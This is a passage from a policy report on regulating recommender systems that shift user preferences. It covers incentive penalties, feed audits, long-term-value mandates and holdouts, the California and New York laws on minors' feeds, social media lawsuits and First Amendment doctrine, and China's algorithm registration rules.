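The learned model was much better at ranking recommenders than at measuring how much each one shifts preferences. For the planning system without a penalty, the true value of *D* against the random-feed path was 8.58, but the model estimated 3.53. If a law had set a limit of 5, this recommender would have passed based on the model's estimate. A regulator could more safely require a company to show that a new recommender shifts preferences less than the old one.

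Estimates would probably be less accurate for real users than for simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, which would require more data, collected under many different recommenders. Some real feeds will also not reward manipulation as the simulation did. They use "preferences" to mean whatever drives a user's next choice, so their model does not represent long-term goals such as getting fit.

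No law described here requires such a forecast. In the EU, it would fit the Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks before launching a function with a critical impact. The regulator would then only have to prove that the company skipped or ignored the forecast, which is easier than proving that the feed changed anyone's preferences.

### What a penalty does in the ten-round example

Suppose the system's score falls by λ clicks for each unit of change in the user's probability of clicking on item B. Always showing B raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.70, a change of 0.50, and scores 4.25 − 0.5λ. Always showing A leaves the probability unchanged and scores 3.0. Always showing A therefore scores higher once λ exceeds 2.5.

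A smaller penalty doesn't produce a smaller shift. If the system shows B in *k* rounds and A in the others, its score is

3 − 0.125*k* + 0.025*k*² − 0.05λ*k*

Because of the *k*² term, the score is always highest with B in every round or in none. A penalty of 2.4 doesn't reduce the shift at all, while a penalty of 2.6 removes it.

The necessary penalty also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over 20 rounds, always showing B earns 13.2 clicks, because the probability of a click reaches 1 after sixteen showings and stays there. Always showing A earns 6.0. The difference is 7.2 clicks and the change in probability is 0.80, so λ has to exceed 7.2/0.80, or 9. If a regulator set λ at 3 after studying a ten-round system and the company then doubled the planning period, the penalty would not stop the system from always showing B.

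The same penalty would keep the system from helping a user who wants to acquire the taste. If B is a series of running videos and the user wants to enjoy running, a ten-round system with λ at 3 will still never show them. The company could exempt people who ask for the change, but it would then have to elicit their meta-preferences, which raises the problems described earlier.

### Later proposals

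Ashton and Franklin consider penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but object to using a random feed to define the right kind. They also discuss two alternatives. In one, the recommender serves each user according to the preferences that person would have had without it, so changing them would not raise its score. In the other, designers stop the system from raising its score by changing the user. They think both alternatives share the penalty's defect of not distinguishing welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

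A 2023 survey by Carroll and colleagues distinguishes removing a system's incentive to influence users from hiding it. A heavy penalty removes the incentive, because influencing the user no longer increases the system's total reward. Designers can hide the incentive by training the system on the false assumption that its recommendations don't affect the user's later state. The system then has no reason to plan a shift in the user's preferences, but it can still cause one by accident, as the next-choice recommender did in the 2022 simulation. Changing the training method may also expose the incentive again, as Krueger and colleagues found.

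The limits on movement in *Constructive Alignment* would avoid the all-or-nothing behaviour of the ten-round example. Any rule requiring companies to model how users change would also need to stop them from using those models to steer users, as Hou and colleagues do.

### Comparing a feed with a baseline

An outside auditor can't easily forecast preferences, because the forecast depends on the company's records. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes an audit that requires much less information, in which the auditor submits a user profile, which can be invented, and examines the resulting feed. A regulator can use the audit to enforce any rule that requires an algorithm to treat two inputs similarly. One of the paper's examples is a rule that medical advice about COVID-19 should not depend on a user's politics. To limit preference change, a regulator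 might submit profiles of two invented 15-year-olds, identical except that one has watched ten fasting videos to the end, and require that both receive similar content about food.

Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, replaced the second profile with a baseline feed for the same user, such as the chronological feed or a random selection from the accounts and pages the user follows. The platform passes if the auditor can't confidently tell the two feeds apart by their likely effects on the user's decisions.

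The auditor never sees any decisions. Instead, the audit works as follows:

1. The auditor collects *m* posts from each feed and describes each post in numbers, such as how strongly it promotes dieting.
2. The auditor fits the same type of statistical distribution to both feeds. This gives two sets of *r* parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, which might be the average and the spread.
3. The auditor calculates (θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ *I* (θ₁ − θ₂). Here *I* is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a feed reveals its parameters. The 2023 version does this twice, with the information from each feed in turn.
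4. The platform fails if either result exceeds (2/*m*) × *c*. The number *c* comes from the chi-squared distribution with *r* degrees of freedom, and depends on α, the rate of false alarms that the auditor will accept.

Suppose the auditor scores 30 posts from each feed for how strongly they promote dieting, estimates each feed's average and standard deviation, and sets α at 0.01. Then *c* is 9.21 and the threshold is about 0.61. If both feeds have a standard deviation of 1, the platform fails when their averages differ by more than about 0.78. With 300 posts from each feed, it fails when they differ by more than about 0.25.

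Cen and Shah connect this calculation to decisions by imagining a "most gullible user", who absorbs and believes everything in a feed. If even this user would form nearly the same beliefs from either feed, then the decisions of more sceptical users should not reveal which feed they saw.

The paper proves that when two feeds come from the same distribution, the audit wrongly fails the platform with probability at most α, provided the feeds are very long. If the distribution has only one parameter, no other unbiased test with the same false-alarm rate catches more violations. The paper doesn't claim this for distributions with several parameters.

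This guarantee mostly protects the platform. Passing means only that the auditor lacked the evidence to tell two feeds apart. With 30 posts, a true difference of half a standard deviation would usually pass. The auditor can detect more of these differences by lengthening the feeds or accepting more false alarms, but someone still has to decide how large a difference matters.

The proof also assumes that a feed's posts are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption fits rabbit holes poorly, because each recommendation depends on how the user reacted to earlier ones. If a feed drifts from recipes to fasting over eight months, an auditor who checks a single day's feed may find nothing wrong, whichever day they choose. Cen and colleagues say auditors can extend the method to several feeds. The choice of numbers in the first step also matters, because an audit that scores posts only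 for politics will miss a change in content about food.

Complying may cost a platform nothing if, roughly, it can freely vary some feature of the feed that doesn't affect its income. For example, a platform that earns money from the average position of the posts but not from their spread can keep the profitable average and add variety until the audit can no longer tell the two feeds apart. A platform that earns more from a narrow feed doesn't meet this condition. In the 2023 paper's simulations, which represented each post as a single number, slightly more varied feeds also passed more often. Neither paper tested a real platform.

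### Replacing engagement with long-term value

Both methods limit how far a recommender may go in pursuit of engagement. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving it a different goal. The report comes from a group of academics and industry veterans convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre. It recommends that platforms offer a feed that serves "long-term value to users", meaning people's considered, forward-looking preferences and aspirations. Minors would get this feed by default, as would adults in countries whose law allows such a rule.

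The platform would decide how to measure this value, but it would have to use evidence that users had supplied deliberately. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds* puts this into legal language. It calls the permitted evidence "high-value data", which includes settings, search queries, explicit ratings and survey answers, as well as predictions of them, but not clicks, likes or viewing time. A platform without such data about minors would have to give them a non-personalised feed.

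Moehring and colleagues also want companies to disclose what they train recommenders to do. A platform would list every input and sort the weights into four groups by importance. Companies would multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal before reporting it, because a platform could otherwise hide a large weight by changing the units. For example, measuring viewing time in seconds instead of minutes would reduce its weight to a sixtieth without changing the ranking. A company that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, would have to explain how it constructed the reward. That would help a regulator investigating manipulation under the AI Act.

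Jonathan Stray, a member of the group, defends ranking by engagement. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, he says it is good for long-term retention and isn't universally bad for users. People who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. This is a fair objection to treating every click as a sign of weakness. But people also return out of habit, so retention alone can't show whether they are glad they did.

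A more serious problem is that looking further ahead doesn't stop a recommender from changing people. The planning system in the ten-round example already plans for the long term. If the numbers were satisfaction ratings instead of clicks, it would still show B every time, because users who come to like B give higher ratings later. Alice's assistant would do well on a survey after 12 months for the same reason.

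If a law requires a platform to *maximise* a survey score, training rewards the recommender for changing users so that they give better answers. This incentive is weaker if the platform only has to *report* the score and trains the recommender on something else. Some of the bills that have followed *Better Feeds* use the word "maximize".

### Year-long control groups

The third part of *Better Feeds* would require every platform to maintain a holdout, a representative group of users who don't receive product changes for at least 12 months. The platform would start a new group each year and compare it with everyone else. It would publish how many people in each group were still active after one, six and twelve months, what they said about their experience, and measures of harm or benefit such as well-being. An independent auditor would check the results.

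These experiments would counteract a bias in how companies test their products. A change that reduces annoying notifications may lower daily use at first but improve satisfaction over a year. A company that stops the test after two weeks sees only the drop in use. Moehring and colleagues expect that requiring companies to publish annual results would make them care more about the later effects.

The auditor has to examine the holdout's feed as well as the numbers. If the company stops retraining the models that serve the holdout, that group's feed will deteriorate and the new product will look better than it is. *Better Feeds* also lets companies give the holdout any change meant to prevent direct and immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue. That exception would cover safeguards like the ones TikTok withheld from its control group.

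A large platform needs only a small share of its users in the holdout. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in a retention rate of about 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a company needs about 20,000 people in the holdout. That is 0.002 per cent of a billion users but 10 per cent of 200,000. To get equally precise results for the heaviest 1 per cent of users, it would need 20,000 people from that group. It could recruit disproportionately from them, as *Better Feeds* recommends, or enlarge the whole holdout to two million.

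The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes other practical problems. Most platforms run no holdout experiments for longer than a business quarter. Surveys take effort to design, produce inconsistent answers and can annoy users. Companies can predict long-term results from short-term measures, but they need long experiments to check those predictions. They also tend to overestimate the benefit of their most successful experiments, because luck usually contributes to the best results in a large batch.

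For preference change, the main weakness is that people in the holdout still use last year's version of the recommender. If both versions push users towards gambling clips at the same rate, the experiment will show no effect. It measures only the effect of what the company changed during the year, which may be a small part of the feed's total effect on people.

A company can also withhold the recommender itself from some users. *Better Feeds* reports that Twitter kept a group without personalised feeds continuously for years, so this is feasible at scale. However, the published study of that group was about the amplification of political content, not changes in what users wanted. A law could require such a group in addition to the annual holdout, and require the company to ask both groups which interests they had gained and whether they welcomed them.

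### Bills and laws in American states

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) turned the recommendations into a draft that state legislators could copy. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), a bill introduced in March, follows it closely. By default, any recommender that uses personal data would have to "maximize one or more long-term user value metrics", for adults as well as minors. Companies would have to run a 12-month holdout for every change to a recommender's design and pay for an annual audit.

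A user or the state's attorney general could establish a violation by showing that the company had failed to do these things, without evidence that the feed had harmed or changed anyone. Damages would be at least $5,000 per user per violation, so a platform with a million users in Minnesota could owe $5 billion for one violation affecting all of them. But the company would choose its own metric, and the phrase "one or more" would allow it to choose only the one that conflicts least with engagement.

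The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3454* (2026), filed in February, contains the same duty to maximise and would take effect in January 2027. An Alabama bill is narrower. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions Aimed at Creating Better Algorithmic* (2026), it would require platforms to disclose inputs and weights and to honour users' stated preferences, but it does not include holdouts or a long-term default.

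A related Minnesota statute, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), already requires platforms to publish information about how they work. The 2025 text covered all product experiments on 1,000 or more users, including their effects on how much people viewed content that they themselves rated as high or low quality. The legislature has since amended the section. This duty is less burdensome than a holdout mandate because companies report experiments they would have run anyway. But it gives them no reason to run longer experiments, and it might discourage those whose results could embarrass them.

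### Which baseline should count?

Every method in this section compares users or their feeds with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. In the ten-round example, suppose λ is 7 and the penalty applies to a difference in either direction between the user's final probability of clicking on B and the baseline. One possible baseline is the result of a random feed, which would show B in half the rounds and so bring the user to 0.45 on average. Another is the user's own goal, which might be 0.60.

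| Baseline | Probability of a click on B at the baseline | Rounds in which the system shows B | User's final probability | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Random feed | 0.45 | 5 | 0.45 | 3.0 |
| User's own goal | 0.60 | 8 | 0.60 | 3.6 |

Every row has the same user, items and penalty, and in each one the system ends exactly at the baseline. With a penalty this strong, whoever chooses the baseline also chooses the user's final preferences.

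Each option has a drawback. Initial preferences are the easiest to record, but the 2023 survey by Carroll and colleagues points out that people change without any manipulation and that many changes are good, as when a news feed keeps someone informed. A random feed allows for change, but its effect depends on the catalogue. If 90 per cent of the available videos were about gambling, a growing interest in gambling would count as natural. Using the user's own goal respects what the person wants, but the company has to ask for it, and the feed may already have influenced the answer.

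Cen and colleagues prefer a baseline built from the accounts a user follows, because then neither a legislator nor the platform decides what is acceptable. They accept that someone who follows conspiracy theorists will have a baseline full of conspiracy theories. But in the experiment on X, the algorithmic feed changed whom people followed, so an auditor who used those people's chronological feeds as the baseline would treat part of the algorithm's influence as their free choice. The auditor could instead use the accounts each user followed on the day they joined, but that list soon goes out of date, and new users may follow hardly anyone.

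If the law lets the company choose the baseline, it can pick whichever one makes its feed look harmless. If a regulator chooses, officials decide which changes in people's tastes count as normal. Carroll and colleagues avoided relying on a single baseline in their 2022 experiments by penalising departures from two at once. A regulator could do something similar by requiring companies to report results against several baselines and investigating first where all of them show a large shift. This would probably catch the feed that leads from recipes to fasting. Neither this approach nor more data would settle the case of the reluctant runner, where the baselines give different results because they reflect different views of what a recommender owes its users.

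## Restricting feeds for minors and suing platforms in the United States

California and New York have passed laws that stop platforms from personalising a minor's feed unless a parent consents. Many state governments, and people who say a platform harmed them, are suing companies over the design of their services. Neither approach requires proof that a feed changed what anyone wants. But both must be compatible with the First Amendment, which protects free speech and limits American legislators much more than free speech law limits European ones.

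### What California's SB 976 restricts

SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024, prohibits services from giving minors an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent. Davila (2026), the federal judge hearing the main challenges, explains in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* that a feed counts as addictive if it recommends, selects or prioritises several pieces of media "generated or shared by users" based on information the user provided or that is otherwise associated with them or their device. The state therefore has to show what data a feed uses, but not that the feed is addictive in any ordinary sense.

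The law still allows a platform to choose media for a minor using:

- information that it doesn't keep linked to the user or device and that doesn't draw on past activity
- search terms that are unrelated to the user or device
- privacy and accessibility settings, technical details of the device, and signals that the user is a minor
- the user's explicit requests to see, block or reprioritise particular media or creators
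- the next item in an existing series by the same creator, if it doesn't play automatically

Private messages are also exempt. A teenager can follow accounts and see their posts, but the platform can't use the time she spends on some videos to choose similar ones to show her.

For the 15-year-old in the dieting example, this would mean that watching fasting videos no longer led the platform to offer her more. She could still search for them or follow people who post them. The platform could also presumably show all teenagers whatever is most popular, which could still shift their tastes.

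Services must also offer parents a daily time limit on personalised feeds, set at one hour unless the parent changes it, and a way to make a non-personalised feed the child's default. The law covers any site or app where a personalised feed of content from users is a significant part of the service, with exemptions for some shopping, review and cloud storage sites. It would not cover the jazz service, because the recordings there don't come from users.

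California can enforce these provisions for now. On 5 August 2026, Davila refused to block them for Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Later that month, he also refused to suspend them during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California filed its arguments with the appeals court in October.

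A newer California law, signed on 10 September 2026, restricts algorithmic feeds and autoplay for under-16s. *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only the state can enforce it. At the maximum fine of $50,000 per child, a platform that broke the law with 100,000 children would owe $5 billion. KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates* reports that Google, Meta and TikTok have already gone to court over the new restrictions.

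### New York's SAFE for Kids Act

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, also passed in 2024, takes effect on 25 January 2027. It requires parental consent before a platform gives anyone under 18 a personalised feed or sends them notifications at night. Without consent, apps such as TikTok and Instagram would have to limit minors' feeds to posts from accounts they follow, according to WIND-AM's *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape*, an Associated Press report on the draft rules.

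The final rules, published in July 2026, narrow the law to services that rely heavily on such feeds. Global Dating Insights' *New York Finalizes Act to Restrict Addictive Social Feeds for Minors* gives the threshold as 20 per cent of the time monthly users spend on the service. A platform just above that threshold could escape the law by shifting some of its users' time to search or messaging, without changing its feed.

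### Checking everyone's age

A platform can't identify minors without also checking adults. Until the end of 2026, SB 976 applies only to users a company actually knows are minors. The federal appeals court for California explains in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025) that from 1 January 2027, the company must apply the restrictions to everyone it hasn't "reasonably determined" to be an adult.

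In New York, users who say they are over 17 will have to verify their age. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation* (2026) lists government identification, an image or video, and cross-checks of email addresses and phone numbers as possible methods. The rules set standards for accuracy, reliability and privacy but don't prescribe a technology, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026).

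Each method reduces users' privacy. An identity document ties an account to a legal name, which matters to someone who uses the account to read about an illness or criticise an employer. A face scan creates sensitive data that a thief could steal. Davila found in an earlier ruling that some tools can estimate age in the background without asking the user for anything. But inferring age from someone's behaviour is itself a form of profiling, which these laws are meant to keep away from children.

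Errors in age checks are a further drawback. Suppose a platform has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its age check is right 95 per cent of the time for both groups. It would treat 45,000 adults as minors and 5,000 minors as adults. The misclassified adults could then provide better proof of age or accept a feed without personalisation. Losing personalisation is a milder penalty than losing the account, and some may prefer the new feed, but they would not have chosen it.

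In 2025 the appeals court declined to rule on the age checks because California hadn't yet written the rules for them. Once companies have to follow those rules, judges can weigh the actual burden on adults.

### How plaintiffs get past Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a woman sued a video app because a user's fasting advice made her ill, the app would probably win early in the case.

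Plaintiffs therefore sue over what the company built. In a negligence claim, they argue that the company failed to take reasonable care in designing or running the service. In a product liability claim, they argue that the design was defective, as they might with a car. They may also argue that the company failed to warn users of a known danger. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, an influential 2021 precedent, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously before a fatal crash. Snap could have removed the filter without policing anyone's messages.

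This reasoning fits autoplay and endless scrolling well, because a company can change them without removing any posts. It fits ranking less well, because a safer ranking shows people different posts, so the company can argue that the claim is really about content. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2019, when it held that Section 230 protected a website's recommendations.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, took a different view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died attempting the "Blackout Challenge" after TikTok's algorithm recommended her a video that encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims about it. The court suggested that Section 230 might have barred the claims if Nylah had found the video by searching.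 The decision revived the lawsuit but did not decide whether TikTok was liable.

Under *Anderson*, platforms lose Section 230 protection if ranking is their own speech, but they should then gain First Amendment protection. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* points out that Davila's ruling on SB 976 undermines this trade-off, because he held that personalised feeds probably aren't the companies' speech. A court could leave platforms with neither defence by treating ranking as their own conduct, which Section 230 doesn't cover, and finding that it expresses nothing, so the First Amendment doesn't protect it.

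### The 2026 trials

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood and had depression and anxiety. The jury found that both companies had been negligent in the "design or operation" of their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). It also found that they had failed to warn of the dangers. The vote on every question was ten to two, according to Good Morning America, which met the nine-vote minimum for a civil verdict in California.

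The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of it from Meta, and another $3 million to punish the companies. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports punitive damages of $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from Google. Meta's total was therefore $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million.

Both companies said they would appeal. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

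Meta's point about complexity is serious, but a jury can find that a platform was a "substantial factor" in an illness that also had other causes. A jury can also examine one person's history in detail, which wasn't possible in the experiments on thousands of users. But it still has to guess how the plaintiff would have fared without the apps, and another jury could interpret similar evidence differently.

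A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state had brought. That case concerned Meta's failure to protect young users from child predators, so it has little bearing on preference change.

Many more cases are pending in the federal courts. Meta asked the Ninth Circuit to stop them under Section 230, but on 10 August 2026 the court dismissed the appeal as premature. It said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the ruling let about 2,400 suits continue without deciding whether Section 230 defeats them. The ruling also cleared the way for a trial of four states' claims against Meta, scheduled for 18 August, with $1.4 trillion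 at stake.

### What *Moody v. NetChoice* protected

Free speech is the main objection to restricting feeds. Companies can also raise it against damages, since an award punishes speech if the harmful act was speech. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts, and NetChoice, a trade association that includes Meta and Google, sued. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts because those courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that platforms engage in protected expression when they apply their own content standards to their main feeds, much as newspaper editors do when they decide what to print.

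The majority said in a footnote that it wasn't dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online" without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether an algorithm that simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like expresses anything.

SB 976 falls largely within that gap. NetChoice brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law for everyone, and an as-applied challenge, which concerns particular companies. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected both challenges to the feed restrictions. The facial challenge required NetChoice to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its constitutional ones, but NetChoice hadn't shown how the law would affect the many sites it might cover. Nelson lists ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com as possible examples of such sites.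 NetChoice also couldn't bring the as-applied challenge for its members, because the outcome depended on how each company's algorithm worked.

The court said that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and that one that only gives users what they appear to want probably isn't expressive. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sued individually, with evidence about their own systems. Their suits led to Davila's ruling of August 2026.

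### Is ranking a form of speech?

The platforms have good arguments that ranking a feed is expression. Engineers decide what a ranking should reward, and "this is worth your time" is an opinion. YouTube told the court that it optimises for long-term satisfaction, which requires some judgement about what satisfies people. A bookseller who recommends a novel because a customer liked a similar one is expressing a view. The Supreme Court has also held that a parade doesn't need a single clear message to be protected. Newspapers keep their rights as editors even though they choose stories partly because readers want them.

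Teenagers have their own First Amendment rights. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, argues that the law stops them from receiving recommended speech. Davila answered that they can still search for anything. But YouTube has 20 billion videos, and teenagers can't search for a hobby they have never heard of. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, likewise objects that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content they seem to enjoy.

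The opposing argument is that the company never chooses the content. Meta's models predict how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and the system combines these predictions into one score. California argues that a platform tells each user they will find "blank" interesting, and the algorithm fills in the blank. Davila gave the example of a user who sees cat videos because of past viewing, not because of Meta's opinion of cats. He called the result "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests. The privacy group EPIC (2026) similarly describes engagement-maximising features as a content-agnostic choice. A feed may even recommend self-harm posts that the company's own rules condemn, which is hard to describe as the company's editorial view.

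SB 976 also lets platforms apply those rules and rank posts by their own judgement, as long as they don't use the minor's data. This seems to me the state's best argument, because it holds even if some ranking is speech. The platforms' best reply is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using data on doctors' prescriptions in their marketing. Davila distinguished that case because the companies' sales representatives already had a message, and the data only helped them deliver it.

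His distinction between ranking and content standards is weaker, because he acknowledged that moderation can include demoting posts. A company's values and its predictions may therefore both affect where a post appears. *Moody*'s footnote concerns feeds that respond *solely* to behaviour, so Meta argues that it does not cover Facebook's feed.

Even if the appeals court agrees with the companies, SB 976 could survive. Courts apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass, to laws that target particular content. They apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, which must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Ninth Circuit has held that SB 976 as a whole is content-neutral. It upheld the rule that makes minors' accounts private by default, reasoning that private accounts logically reduce screen time. But it blocked a rule that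 hid the number of likes, because that rule targeted a particular message.

The proposals in Minnesota and Illinois to make recommenders maximise long-term value may be more vulnerable than SB 976. SB 976 bans the use of certain data, while these proposals would require a platform's ranking to aim for a particular goal, which is closer to telling an editor what to print.

### Why changing minds is usually a reason for protection

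Most of the research described so far treats a shift in people's opinions as a possible harm, but First Amendment law normally treats changing opinions as the purpose of speech. In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court wrote that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". The reasoning is that a government able to suppress speech because it persuades people could suppress its most effective critics, so listeners have to judge for themselves. In *Moody*, Texas wanted to correct what it saw as bias in feeds, and the Court held that a state can't pursue a better balance of views by overriding private speakers.

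Children's First Amendment rights are only somewhat weaker than adults'. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies the state cited showed correlation, not causation.

A law against shifting political preferences would therefore be hard to defend legally. An American court might see the conservative shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X as successful persuasion, and X's owner could argue that the feed's ranking is an editorial choice. This is one reason to justify feed restrictions as protection against lost sleep, depression and compulsive use, as California did.

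The theory assumes a speaker with something to say and a listener who can weigh it. The planning system in the ten-round example doesn't fit this assumption well, because it moves the user towards item B although nobody at the company has an opinion about B. Davila's reasoning would leave that influence unprotected. If executives had picked B because they thought people should value it, the same influence would look more like protected expression. The EU's AI Act does almost the opposite, because it makes purposeful manipulation easier to punish than an incidental effect.

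The comparison with a mirror is also incomplete, because a mirror doesn't change the person looking into it, while California itself calls personalised feeds "habit-forming". The two positions are still compatible, because a feed can change people without expressing anything, as a slot machine does.

### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

| | Feed restriction | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | SB 976 passed in 2024; age checks start in 2027 | States sued Meta in 2023; first trial scheduled for August 2026 |
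| What the state or plaintiff must prove | The platform used a minor's data for the feed without parental consent | The company was negligent or its design defective, and this contributed to harm |
| Incentive for the company | Make a specific change by a set date | Reduce whatever a future jury might blame |
| Who receives money | The state, through penalties | The injured person, or the state if it sued |

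Neither restricting feeds nor suing platforms has been quick. A restriction can protect children before they are harmed, but companies can challenge it before it takes effect. Kaley used social media as a small child and did not win her verdict until she was 20. Her case gave her compensation, which SB 976 would not have done.

It is much easier to prove that a company has breached a restriction, and companies know what they have to change. YouTube can't tell from the Los Angeles verdict, which found negligence in "design or operation", whether to alter its ranking, its autoplay or its notifications. The cheapest response to a failure-to-warn claim is to add a warning, which would leave the feed as it was.

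The verdict is also small for companies of this size. In 2024, Meta took in $4.2 million roughly every 13 minutes. But if all 2,400 pending suits ended in awards of $6 million, the total would be $14.4 billion. That is enough to justify redesigning a feed, although the plaintiffs won't all win and a successful appeal could remove much of the threat.

Lawsuits can challenge designs that no legislature anticipated, whereas a company can avoid a statutory definition by changing its product. Adults can also sue, while both feed laws cover only minors. But lawsuits compensate people for injuries such as depression, so someone whose tastes changed against their wishes, with no other harm, would have little to sue for.

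Feed restrictions and lawsuits can help each other. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal research, such as the documents that Chapman and Steinberg compared with the European risk reports. If the Ninth Circuit decides that personalised feeds are speech and applies intermediate scrutiny, California will need evidence that the feeds harm children, and the companies' own studies may be the best available.

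## State registration and direction of algorithms in China

China regulates feeds on the assumption that the state may decide which values they should promote, whereas American courts ask whether a rule about feeds interferes with speech. The main Chinese rules are the provisions on algorithmic recommendation that took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them jointly with three government bodies responsible for industry, policing and markets. The provisions gave users a right to switch off personalisation before the EU's comparable rule applied, and they also oblige platforms to spread officially approved values.

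### What the provisions require

Article 17 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) requires providers to offer users either recommendations that ignore their individual characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, with immediate effect. Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags that record their interests. The EU requires only very large platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling, while the Chinese rule applies to providers of any size. The right to delete tags puts part of Ashton and Franklin's proposal into law.

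Article 8 requires companies to review their algorithms, data and results regularly, and prohibits models that lead users to addiction or excessive spending. The provisions don't define either term. For minors, Article 18 also bans pushing content that may affect their physical or mental health. That would probably cover the dieting feed if the user were 15. If she were an adult, the regulator would have to argue that the feed led her to addiction. The jazz service would comply unless it led its listeners to overspend.

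Other articles tell companies what to promote, often in the same parts of the service.

| Part of the service | Limit on the company | Duty that serves state aims |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm as a whole | No models that induce addiction or overspending (Article 8) | Uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy" (Article 6) |
| Interest tags | Users can choose or delete them (Article 17) | No tags based on unlawful or "harmful" information (Article 10) |
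| Front pages and trending lists | No manipulating lists to influence public opinion (Article 14) | Actively show information that fits mainstream values (Article 11) |

"Harmful" information is a separate category from unlawful information, so Article 10 can stop a feed from responding to a user's interest in something legal. The rules on trending lists conflict even more directly, because a company may not rearrange a list to influence public opinion for its own purposes but must use it to promote the values the state prefers.

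### What companies file and what the public sees

The duty to register applies to services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities". The provisions don't define this phrase either, but it concerns political influence more than influence on tastes. The jazz service might not have to register, while a small news app probably would.

Within ten working days of starting the service, the company must file its name, the algorithm's type and where it is used, a self-assessment, and the text it intends to publish. If the paperwork is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display in its app. The company must also report changes to the filed information within ten working days.

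The public sees only part of what companies file. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, examined the registry's user manual and found that companies must list their data sets and submit a security self-assessment, neither of which appears in the public entries. It found no sign that the government receives the algorithms' code, and noted that the self-assessments could range from cursory to comprehensive. Article 24's list of required information doesn't expressly include the training method, although this can affect whether a system shifts preferences. Companies may describe their training in the self-assessments, but outside researchers can't read those.

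Formally, this is registration, since a company files after launch and the regulator checks only that the filing is complete. Generative AI has its own filing process, which may work differently in practice. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* discusses whether that process works as a simple registration or as a licence. A licence would be a much stronger tool of social control because it would let the government control which models go online.

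Without having to show that anyone suffered harm, the regulator can inspect an algorithm, set a deadline for corrections and demand technical help and data. If a company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, the regulator can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000), unless another law sets a different penalty. It must also order the company to temporarily suspend updates, which would cost a large video app far more than the fine.

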